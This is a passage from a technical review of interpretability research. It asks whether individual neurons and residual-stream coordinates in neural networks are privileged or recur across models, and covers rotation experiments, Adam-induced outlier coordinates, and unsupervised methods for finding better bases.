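| Affective ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Within syntax, the original axes seemed to have a larger advantage for agreement and irregular word forms than for purely structural matters, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. This modestly supports looking for grammatical number in single units. Results were least consistent for affective ratings, the set closest to sentiment, where the original axes did worse than random ones in three of the twelve models.

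The high scores in the last column show that better directions for these properties exist and can be roughly perpendicular, but not that a single rotation would make the whole layer interpretable. When the target is a single label, the best rotation only has to turn one axis towards it, so its score is essentially that of a linear probe. The shared rotation has to fit 23 labels and ratings at once, but even the smallest of these models has hundreds of axes, so most of them don't have to match any label or rating.

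De Varda and colleagues also tested whether a readout needs fewer units in the original basis. After scaling every unit to the same variance, they fitted a linear probe with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) for each feature set and measured the kurtosis of the weights. High kurtosis means a few units carry most of the weight. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones.

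A probe can therefore concentrate its weight on relatively few residual-stream coordinates, but those coordinates don't necessarily track the property individually, and the model's later layers don't necessarily read from them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

To see when the preference for the original axes arises, they compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, at 29 points during training and in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original axes beat random ones by an average of 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end, the gap had grown in every size and averaged 0.014. The largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. Most of the preference is therefore learned, though the architecture may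 contribute a little. De Varda and colleagues mention the Adam optimiser as a possible cause, because it scales the update of each weight separately. *Contravariance Theory* instead attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task.

### What a gap of 0.02 can support

The gap is unlikely to be a statistical accident. It was positive in all twelve model pairs and in all 32 combinations of four depths and eight targets, and it was significant in 28 of those combinations. The twelve pairs are not fully independent because each includes Pythia-160M and all use the same 627 sentences. Results for the brain and for linguistic features, which don't use Pythia-160M as the reference, make it less likely that one unusual model explains the gap.

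One result depends on the matching rule. When the researchers matched units only on positive correlations, the original units' advantage over rotated ones became marginal in one of the two brain experiments. They traced this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all the units vary in the same direction along one shared axis. The original units therefore can't match voxels that respond in the opposite direction, but some of the rotated units can.

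The gap is also small, since random axes keep about 93% of the original score. Most of the agreement between single axes therefore depends little on which axes the researcher uses. Variance concentrated in a few shared dimensions could explain much of this agreement, as in the earlier chance calculation.

An average over all the units in a layer can also hide large differences between them. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate matches slightly better than a rotated axis would, or that 3% of coordinates match better by 0.7 and the rest have no advantage. The second pattern would resemble Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a few per cent of MLP neurons recur across GPT-2 models, although residual-stream coordinates may behave differently. Only the second pattern would identify particular coordinates that deserve special attention when labelling neurons.

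These results should only slightly increase confidence in a residual-stream coordinate that correlates with sentiment at 0.6. They make it harder to dismiss all such coordinates as arbitrary, but on the affective ratings a fitted direction usually does much better than the best single coordinate. Testing the sentiment coordinate in other models would give more specific evidence. If its closest partner in each of several separately trained models matched it much better than any rotated axis did, the coordinate itself would be a plausible unit to study.

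### Axes that matter to a network but do not recur

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about whether neurons recur across networks. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 and paired their neurons one-to-one to maximise total covariance. At all but the narrowest widths, the trained networks matched less well by this measure than two networks with random weights.

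Brown and colleagues also varied the width of the networks, up to 32 times the original. Earlier work had found that if the neurons in one wide network were reordered to match those in another, the two networks' weights could be averaged with little loss of accuracy. This suggested that wide networks learn nearly the same neurons. Brown and colleagues found that averaging worked better in wider networks, but how well the neurons matched hardly changed. Wide networks also coped better with being averaged with a random network, so their tolerance of noise can explain much of the improvement.

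Khosla and Williams used the same architecture and images and concluded that trained networks do share axes. Brown and colleagues' baseline was untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams used the same trained networks with their axes rotated. Both results can be correct if untrained networks match well for reasons unrelated to their axes.

For example, suppose each layer has 4,096 neurons and the activations of two untrained networks vary in the same ten dimensions. By the earlier calculation, even random axes would match at about 0.90. Suppose training then spreads the activity over 1,000 dimensions, so that random axes match at only 0.12, and the trained neurons match at 0.30. The trained neurons would match far less well than the untrained ones but much better than rotated axes in the same network. This is only a possible explanation, because Brown and colleagues did not report the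 number of dimensions. The Pythia results fit it in one respect. In the four larger model sizes, the scores for the original, random and best axes all rose early in training, dropped, and then partly recovered, while the gap between original and random axes slowly grew.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network could work equally well with different axes. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied a random rotation to the output of a layer just before its nonlinear function. They froze the rotated layer and retrained all the later layers on the original data. In a linear network, the next layer could learn to reverse the rotation. In this network, retraining could not restore the lost accuracy, and the loss was greater when the rotated layer was deeper. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the error rose about as much as it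 did when those layers had random, untrained weights.

The two-neuron layer shows how this can happen. If its axes are aligned with sentiment and formality, the formal complaint is at (−1, 1) and the casual complaint is at (−1, −1). A ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are 1 apart. With the rotated axes from the table, the reviews are at (−1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, −1.4). The ReLU turns these into (0, 0) and (0.2, 0), which are only 0.2 apart, so later layers have a much smaller difference to use. A rotation before the ReLU changes which distinctions survive it, and no later rotation can restore those the ReLU has removed.

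So a basis can be privileged without being convergent. Each network depends on its own axes because its nonlinear function acts on them, but many other sets of axes may work equally well, and different training runs can produce different ones. For example, one network could compute *xy* by squaring *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, as in the earlier identity. Another could use 2*xy* = (*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*² and square *x* + *y*, *x* and *y*. The first network's unit for *x* − *y* has no exact match in the second. If *x* and *y* are independent and have equal variance, the closest matches are the units for *x* and *y*, which correlate with it at only 0.71 in magnitude.

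The retraining experiment shows that the choice of axes matters, but it doesn't show that the original neurons correspond to features. Brown and colleagues used a random rotation and did not look for a carefully chosen one, which might do much less damage.

When they trained a second network with its first two blocks copied from the first network and frozen, the neurons in later layers matched much better, both in a convolutional network and in an image transformer. Removing the nonlinear functions from a ResNet's residual stream made little difference to this effect, so a linear residual stream does not seem to be its cause. The choice of axes in later layers may instead depend on what the early layers learn. Researchers looking for recurring neurons should therefore check how much the networks had in common before training, because a match between two models fine-tuned from the same base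 model is much weaker evidence than a match between models trained separately from the start.

### Shared features that neuron matching can miss

Two networks can represent exactly the same features and still have few matching neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, derive the effect for networks that store shared features in different combinations. Let Z be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The activations of the two networks are

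Y₁ = ZA₁ and Y₂ = ZA₂,

where each column of A₁ or A₂ lists how much each feature contributes to one neuron. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and scale each column of A₁ and A₂ to a length of 1. The correlations between the neurons of the two networks are then the entries of

A₁ᵀA₂.

The score depends only on how each network arranges the features. A one-to-one match is perfect only if the two networks have the same columns, apart from their order and signs. Otherwise the score is below 1, even though both networks represent the same features.

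If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its best partner mixes that feature equally with two others, the two neurons correlate at 1/√3, or 0.58. With *n* features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√*n*. Both networks might instead mix features in pairs but pair them differently. For example, one network might combine features 1 and 2 in one neuron and 3 and 4 in the next, while the other combines 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. Each neuron then shares one of its two features with its best partner, and with equal weights the two neurons correlate at 0.5.

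The formula applies to any linear mixing, including an ordinary rotation, so a poor match between neurons doesn't prove superposition. If the networks differ only by a rotation, a rotation can align their axes perfectly. If each network stores more features than it has neurons, a rotation may not be enough, because the networks may have kept different combinations of the features. But Longon and colleagues show that the matching score on the recovered features is 1 if compressed sensing can recover the sparse features exactly from both networks.

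Longon and colleagues tested the idea on small ReLU networks trained to represent 64 sparse features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, training two networks of each size from different random seeds. Both networks with 32 neurons represented nearly all the features but arranged them differently. Across the three sizes, almost every neuron's feature weights had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' learned features, or latents, instead of the neurons. This greatly increased the correlations for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, to nearly 1 for the largest. The correlations fell for networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks represented different features.

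Results in larger image classifiers were mostly similar. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks trained from different seeds and two image transformers, each at an intermediate and a deep layer. Sparse autoencoders improved the match in every case except ResNet50's intermediate layer, where they worsened it. The researchers suggest that features in that layer may already be well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. Nobody knows the true features of real networks, and the researchers acknowledge that an autoencoder could improve the match by constructing new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

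Superposition can lower even similarity scores that don't depend on the choice of axes. Liu and colleagues studied representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities across networks. If two networks each store the same *n* features in *m* neurons, with independent random arrangements, the score is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it is about 0.09, even though all the features may be recoverable if few enough are active at once.

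The scores can therefore rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two other networks each have 500 neurons and also 1,000 features, but share only half of those features. The same calculation gives a score of about 0.17, nearly twice that of the pair with identical features. Liu and colleagues confirmed such reversals in simulations. The reversal depends on the two networks arranging their features independently. Liu and colleagues note that real networks may not do so, since the brains of different individuals and even different species have very similar neurons for some visual features.

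They also compared the image models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, a sparse autoencoder's latents for one model predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's neurons did. But they trained the autoencoders on both models together, partly to predict each model's activations from the other's, and this may explain some of the improvement. Longon and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each network and also found that one network's latents generally predicted another network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. When they used latents for both networks, linear prediction was usually worse than with neurons for both, which they attribute partly to the combined errors of two imperfect autoencoders.

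## Why training makes some axes special

Separately trained networks match better on their original axes than on rotated ones, but the matching tests don't show why. The main possible causes are the nonlinear functions inside a network and the algorithm that trains it. Nonlinear functions act on individual MLP neurons but not on individual residual-stream coordinates. Some training algorithms treat each weight separately, which can affect both kinds of axis. The reason to treat an axis as special therefore depends on which part of a transformer it comes from.

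### Nonlinear functions and MLP neurons

As the two-neuron example showed, a rotation before a ReLU changes which differences between inputs survive. For example, a ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so no later weights can separate them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first keeps the outputs distinct.

Other changes are harmless. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output, since ReLU(2*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*), and halving the weights that read the neuron restores the original function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which invertible linear changes before a nonlinear function another linear change after it can undo. For a ReLU, the only ones are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. For a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, only reordering works. A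 layer with no nonlinear function allows any invertible linear change, including every rotation.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the result on a small convolutional network. They transformed a layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering and rescaling did. This comparison adds a useful control to Brown and colleagues' similar experiment by showing that the loss of accuracy doesn't come simply from disturbing a trained layer.

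The nonlinear function may also explain why neurons were more interpretable than rotated axes in Network Dissection. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, two image classifiers with no activation function on the output of their residual blocks. Rotating the axes did not reduce the share of interpretable units in either model, so training on images is not enough to make single axes more interpretable than rotated ones.

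Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinear function makes activations line up with neurons by applying it along different axes. The experiments used small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. In one network with 24 neurons in the compressed layer, Bird applied tanh, which squashes values to between −1 and 1, along 48 directions, most of which differed from the neurons' axes. Activations should line up with the new directions if the nonlinear function is responsible, and with the neurons if something else is.

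Bird took a pair of directions and swept a cone, extending about 26 degrees on each side, through the plane containing them. At each angle, Bird counted the share of activations inside the cone. After training, but not before, the share peaked when the cone pointed along the directions tanh acted on. In another network, sweeping the cone between the neurons' own axes, or between random directions, gave almost no signal.

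The design rules out some simpler explanations. Bird left out the activation function just before the compressed layer, so tanh could not have shaped that layer's activations directly. Bird also trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. The networks were small and the images simple, but the experiment shows that a nonlinear function can determine which directions the activations favour.

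### When two networks must share their axes

A nonlinear function can make each network depend on its own axes without making different networks end up with the same ones. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove that under certain conditions different networks must end up with the same axes.

Let **z**(*x*) be the inputs to a layer's nonlinear function in one network, and **z**′(*x*) those in another. The two layers are weakly aligned if

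**z**′(*x*) = T**z**(*x*) + **a**

for every input *x* in the task, where T is a matrix that loses no information and **a** is a constant offset. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one network is a rescaled copy of its own partner in the other. Two layers that differ by a rotation are weakly aligned but usually not strongly aligned.

The theorem assumes exact weak alignment at two adjacent layers. It also assumes that the neurons are "used", which for a ReLU means that the task includes inputs on both sides of the neuron's zero point and that the next layer gives the neuron some weight. Under these assumptions, every used neuron in one network must match a distinct neuron in the other.

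The proof for ReLUs depends on the bends they create. If one network applies ReLUs to *x* and *y*, the next layer's response can bend only along the lines *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. A network that applies ReLUs to *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* has its bends along the diagonals. The two layers are weakly aligned before the ReLU, because a rotation and a rescaling turn one pair of inputs into the other. But no linear map can move a bend from one line to another, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if they use these neurons.

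Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task as *m*, the smallest number of used neurons a network of the given architecture needs to reach a certain level of error. If the layer has *d* neurons, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must have a partner. For example, if a task needs 600 used neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must have a partner. Yamins and Nayebi expect *m* to be a substantial share of the layer in many real networks, but they say estimating it would take experiments such as removing neurons or retraining narrower networks.

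The first theorem relies heavily on the assumption of weak alignment. A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer and shows that strong alignment spreads backwards through the network. This theorem requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant neurons, and it allows exceptions for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Whether real networks are minimal, and whether training tends to find the exceptional weights, are open questions. Approximate versions of both theorems cover networks that are only nearly aligned, but Yamins and Nayebi did not calculate the constants needed to apply them to real models.

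Brown and colleagues' finding that trained neurons often match poorly is therefore compatible with the theorems, since their networks may not have met the conditions. The earlier example of two networks that compute *xy* from different squares is also compatible, because the theorems cover ReLUs and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not squaring. Squaring creates no kinks, and different sets of squares can add up to exactly the same function.

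Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to test whether a particular set of axes helps with a task. At one layer in each network, they used soft matching to push the representation either towards a reference network's axes or away from them. The networks pushed towards the reference axes classified more photographs correctly than those pushed away, whichever layer was pushed, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

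This supports the idea that some axes suit a task better than others, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of moving towards the reference from the harm of moving away. Soft matching depends on the information in the whole layer as well as on the axes, so the networks pushed away may have lost useful information. Pushing networks towards a rotated copy of the reference would test the axes more directly.

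*Contravariance Theory* extends the results to MLP neurons in transformers, but not to residual-stream coordinates, which have no kinks of their own. Weak alignment can still spread through the residual stream, so two models could represent the same information there on different axes. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that this explains why an earlier study found no privileged axes in the residual streams of image transformers.

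### Rotating the residual stream

Residual-stream coordinates can rotate without any change in what the model computes, as long as the weights that read and write them rotate too. Let **x** be the residual stream, and suppose an MLP reads it with a matrix W, applies a nonlinear function σ and writes the result back with a matrix V:

F(**x**) = V σ(W**x**).

Now replace **x** with Q**x**, W with WQᵀ and V with QV, where Q is any orthogonal matrix. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the new output is

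QV σ(WQᵀQ**x**) = QV σ(W**x**) = QF(**x**).

The rotation cancels before it reaches the nonlinear function, so every MLP neuron has the same activation as before. Adding the MLP's output to the residual stream gives Q**x** + QF(**x**) = Q(**x** + F(**x**)), which is the old residual stream in rotated coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the argument this way. The argument also applies to attention layers, which read and write the residual stream through matrices too.

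Transformers also normalise the residual stream before passing it to each layer. RMSNorm divides the activations by their root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It usually then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but those scales can be folded into the weights that come next. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). It therefore singles out that one direction, but not the individual coordinate axes.

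In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with RMSNorm gives exactly the same outputs after such a rotation. They also showed how to convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction and the scales into neighbouring weights. They then compressed models by rotating the residual stream onto its principal components and deleting the smallest ones. With 25% of its parameters removed, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been fine-tuned for.

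A residual-stream coordinate might correlate with sentiment at 0.6. A researcher could rotate the model so that this coordinate lay exactly along the direction found by a linear probe. This would raise its correlation to the probe's without changing any of the model's outputs.

### Unusually large coordinates

Trained language models nevertheless treat some residual-stream coordinates differently. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over many coordinates instead of concentrated in one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude at some point in a test batch.

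They also used kurtosis, a more general measure that equals 3 for a Gaussian. They computed it across all the coordinates for a single token, rather than along one axis over many inputs as in the earlier discussion of independent component analysis, and then averaged the result over tokens. If every feature lay along a random direction, a token's coordinates would look like draws from a Gaussian, and the kurtosis would be about 3. One extreme coordinate can raise it far above that. For example, if 1,279 coordinates look Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

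The kurtosis in the trained model was far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, so the large values were tied to the original axes. But a kurtosis of 3 before the rotation would not have proved that the axes were arbitrary, because the features themselves might have been Gaussian.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that had a single learned scale for all coordinates, so that normalisation had no preferred axes. The kurtosis was as high as before or higher.
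- **Rounding in the model's calculations.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated all the weights of the trained model, its test loss of about 3.02 changed by less than it did between training runs with different random seeds.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read and write it. These models performed as well as the original, so the special axes were not necessary for training.

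In one model from the last experiment, every layer used the same rotation. Kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3, but it was as high as in the original model after rotating the activations into the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. In another model, each layer used its own rotation, and only small traces of the effect remained. The large values therefore seem to develop when many layers share the same axes.

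Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam, the algorithm that trained the model, was probably responsible, because it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. They called the conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination and might have missed another mechanism. They had not tested it by training a model with a different algorithm.

### How Adam depends on the axes

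Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Leaving out momentum and some small corrections, the update to weight *i* is

Δ*w*ᵢ = −η *g*ᵢ/√*v*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient, *v*ᵢ is a running average of its square and η sets the overall step size.

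On the first step *v*ᵢ is effectively *g*ᵢ², so Adam moves every weight by the same amount, and the sign of the gradient determines only the direction. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 1. Gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (6.4, 7.8). Adam again moves equally along both axes, but this now changes only the first of the original weights. The two Adam steps are 45 degrees apart even though the error and the starting point are the same, whereas gradient descent would take the same step in both sets of axes.

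Each weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream belongs to a particular residual-stream coordinate. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it can treat those coordinates differently even though the model's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that such updates tend to concentrate large values along single axes. In its image compression experiments, the optimiser SOAP, which rotates the axes before rescaling, spread the variance over more directions.

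Training with another algorithm tests the explanation directly. *S2D* (2026) reviews a 2024 comparison that used a transformer with 12 million parameters and simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) grew past 100 under Adam but stayed near zero throughout training under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference was not due to one model fitting the data less well.

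This is the strongest evidence that Adam causes the large coordinates, but it comes from one small model, and Adam and SGD differ in more than their treatment of the axes. A closer control would be a version of Adam that divides all updates by one shared number. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found mixed results when it compared models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon, an algorithm that does not depend on the axes. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, though, so the large coordinates may already have been there.

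Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted training algorithms by whether they respect rotations. The theory covers models that learn a matrix as a product, W = UVᵀ. Multiplying U and V on the right by the same orthogonal matrix leaves W unchanged, so the original and rotated factors give identical predictions. An algorithm respects rotations if training runs started from the original and rotated factors remain equivalent at every step.

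| Algorithm | What determines the size of an update | Respects the rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | One step size for all weights | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | One shared estimate of gradient size | Yes |
| Muon, Shampoo | Properties of the whole gradient matrix | Yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | A separate estimate for each weight | No |
| signSGD, Lion | The sign of each weight's update | No |
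| Adafactor | Row and column averages of squared gradients | No |

Singh then had nine algorithms try to recover a 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. Every algorithm that respected the symmetry recovered the matrix better than every algorithm that did not. Scalar-Adam's error was 0.20 and Adam's was 0.57. But the broken symmetry accounted for only part of this gap. Singh changed Adam to use one shared estimate for each row, which restores the symmetry but still gives different rows different step sizes, and the error fell only to 0.46. The ranking had exceptions at larger matrix sizes, so knowing whether an algorithm respects the symmetry is not enough to predict what it will learn.

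The same symmetry exists inside attention heads, which compare positions in the text by multiplying two vectors called a query and a key. Rotating both vectors identically leaves the result unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps round like a clock), starting each pair from weights that differed only by such rotations. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, and they received the same data in the same order. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, they continued to match apart from rounding error, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

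The experiment shows that Adam's behavior can depend on a choice of axes that has no effect on the model's predictions. However, these axes are internal to an attention head, so the experiment doesn't measure residual-stream coordinates.

Adam may even depend on the usual axes for its speed. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the update back. With a single random rotation across all the weights, GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly and an image transformer 96% more slowly, while a ResNet was hardly affected. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models showed no such slowdown, but their rotations changed only the residual stream's coordinates and did not mix weights from different layers.

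With Adam, GPT-2 trained faster when Maes and colleagues chose each layer's rotation from the structure of its gradients than when they kept the usual axes. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation of the data could turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage on a classification task.

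### Large coordinates and meaningful coordinates

A coordinate with unusually large values may not represent anything a person could name. If a coordinate is 20 on every token, it can't correlate with sentiment or any other property of the input. But a coordinate that is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones would track sentiment perfectly without raising the kurtosis.

Rotation can remove the large values without affecting the model's behaviour. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to store activations with only four bits per number, which is difficult when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. A value of 20 spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates becomes about 0.56 in each. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the large value being in a single coordinate. But rotation loses no information, and the direction along which the value lies may still be important. *S2D* similarly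 treats the dominant directions as meaningful and their extreme size mainly as a by-product of training.

Even when no coordinate is unusually large, testing whether activations align with an axis doesn't test whether the axis means anything. Bird's main results show that activations cluster around certain directions, but they don't show that those directions represent anything. Bird looked for meaning by comparing categories of photographs along a few hand-picked directions. One direction separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interpreted as a contrast between sea or sky and woodland. Other directions showed no such differences between categories, and Bird calls the results preliminary and the interpretation subjective.

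The evidence about Adam likewise concerns the size of coordinates. It could help explain why de Varda and colleagues found a small preference for the original residual-stream axes, especially since that preference was close to zero before training and grew during it. But they tested whether coordinates recur across models and match labelled properties, using correlations, which don't depend on a coordinate's scale. Adam could therefore make some coordinates large without making them recur or match a property.

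Researchers could settle this by training the same language model with Adam and with scalar-Adam, using several random seeds for each. If Adam makes individual coordinates more meaningful, the original axes should track labelled properties better than randomly rotated axes in the Adam models, but not in the scalar-Adam models. If Adam only makes some coordinates large, the two sets of models should differ in kurtosis but not in how well their coordinates track properties such as sentiment.

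## Searching for a better basis without labels

With enough rated reviews, a linear probe can find a direction for sentiment. A search without ratings needs another rule for choosing directions, and that rule amounts to an assumption about what features look like. Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that important directions have high variance. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that features have non-Gaussian distributions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that few features are active at once. Newer methods use effects on the next layer, distances between activations, or the model's vocabulary.

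### Variance, shape and sparsity

Let **x** be a layer's activations minus their average, and C their covariance matrix. PCA's first direction **u** is the one that maximises the variance

**u**ᵀC**u**

among directions of length 1. Each later direction maximises the variance left at right angles to the earlier ones. ICA first whitens the activations, giving **x̃**, and then looks for the direction whose readings are furthest from Gaussian. If excess kurtosis is the measure, it maximises

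|kurt(**u**·**x̃**)|.

Both methods return at most one axis per dimension.

An SAE has no such limit. It rebuilds the activations as **x̂**, a constant plus a sum of learned directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by an activation *f*ᵢ that is never negative. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

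The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives sparser activations and a less accurate reconstruction.

These criteria can conflict even for the earlier layer with two neurons and four reviews. The table gives scores for three pairs of perpendicular axes. The axes in the last pair lie midway between the sentiment and formality directions, so each end of an axis points toward one kind of review, such as formal praise.

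| Criterion | Neurons 1 and 2 | Sentiment and formality | Midway axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along each axis (PCA) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis along each axis (ICA) | −1.08 | −2 | −1 |
| Total activity per review (SAE penalty) | 1.6 | 2 | 1.41 |

As before, PCA can't distinguish between the axes, while ICA recovers sentiment and formality. The midway axes give the lowest SAE penalty possible with perfect reconstruction. With a small λ, an SAE would therefore tend to learn four directions, one for each kind of review. The direction for formal praise would be easy to interpret, but its activation would correlate with sentiment at only 0.58, slightly less than neuron 1's does.

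The SAE fails here because every review has some sentiment and some formality, so neither feature is sparse. If two independent features each appeared on 1% of inputs, they would occur together on only 0.01%, and a separate direction for the combination would do little to make the SAE's activations sparser.

### Using the next layer to choose the rotation

PCA can rank a direction highly even if later layers ignore it. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to fix this by adding a step based on the network's gradients. They start by rotating the activations onto their principal components, dropping components with almost no variance, and scaling the rest to a variance of 1. Whitening leaves the rotation open, and the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) settles it by favouring directions with a large effect on the next layer. Let J(*x*) be the matrix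 of rates at which the next layer's features change when the current activations change slightly on input *x*. The first direction **v** maximises

Σₓ ‖J(*x*)**v**‖²

among directions of length 1, and later ones do the same at right angles to it. The method then drops directions with almost no effect and scales the others by the size of their effect. It starts at the network's output and works backwards, with the aim of finding features that each interact with only a few features in the next layer.

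The results on small models were mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, a task that such models solve by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 PCA directions across the five models that seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 for LIB. But in four of the five models, PCA directions were as good as LIB directions, or better, at isolating a single frequency.

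LIB did better on small networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. It found one direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. Used as a classifier, the direction in the final layer scored 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the animal-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along that direction, a correlation of 0.73.

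The other 46% of the variance could be noise or a second function, and the same uncertainty applies to a neuron with a correlation of 0.6. To test this, the researchers replaced each photograph's reading with the average for its true category. Accuracy on all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that much of the remaining variance was noise. However, the replacement also gave the network the correct answer on whether each photograph showed an animal or a vehicle, which could have hidden the loss of a second function.

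On the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, LIB directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. For one GPT-2 direction, the top examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the examples with intermediate readings. With either LIB or PCA, removing 80% to 95% of the connections between features raised GPT-2's loss by less than 0.1.

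Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because of superposition, meaning that language models have more features than dimensions. The failure is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it, since the right rotation might exist without LIB's criterion finding it.

### Splitting the space into subspaces

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) looks for groups of axes instead of single ones. The method assumes that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". A network can overlap the directions for such alternatives with little interference, because they never occur together, but it should keep those directions at right angles to the directions for features that vary independently. Each group of alternatives would then occupy its own subspace, with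 superposition only within subspaces.

Neighbour distance minimization (NDM) searches for these subspaces by rotating the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and dividing the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block *s*, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour, *n**, and adjusts R to minimise

(1/*N*) Σₛ Σₙ dist(**ĥ**ₙ⁽ˢ⁾, **ĥ**ₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where **ĥ**ₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the *n*th rotated activation that falls in block *s*. If a block contains one group of alternatives, its points lie along a few lines, and most have a close neighbour. A block that mixes parts of several groups spreads its points out. In the two-neuron layer, with one axis per block, this total is 1.6 for the original neurons and 0 for sentiment and formality, because every review shares its sentiment score with another review, and likewise its formality score.

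The number and size of the blocks also have to come from the data. The method starts with small blocks of equal size and periodically estimates how much information each pair shares. It merges pairs that share too much until no such pair remains.

Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a toy network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. Training placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and NDM recovered the subspaces almost perfectly from the activations alone.

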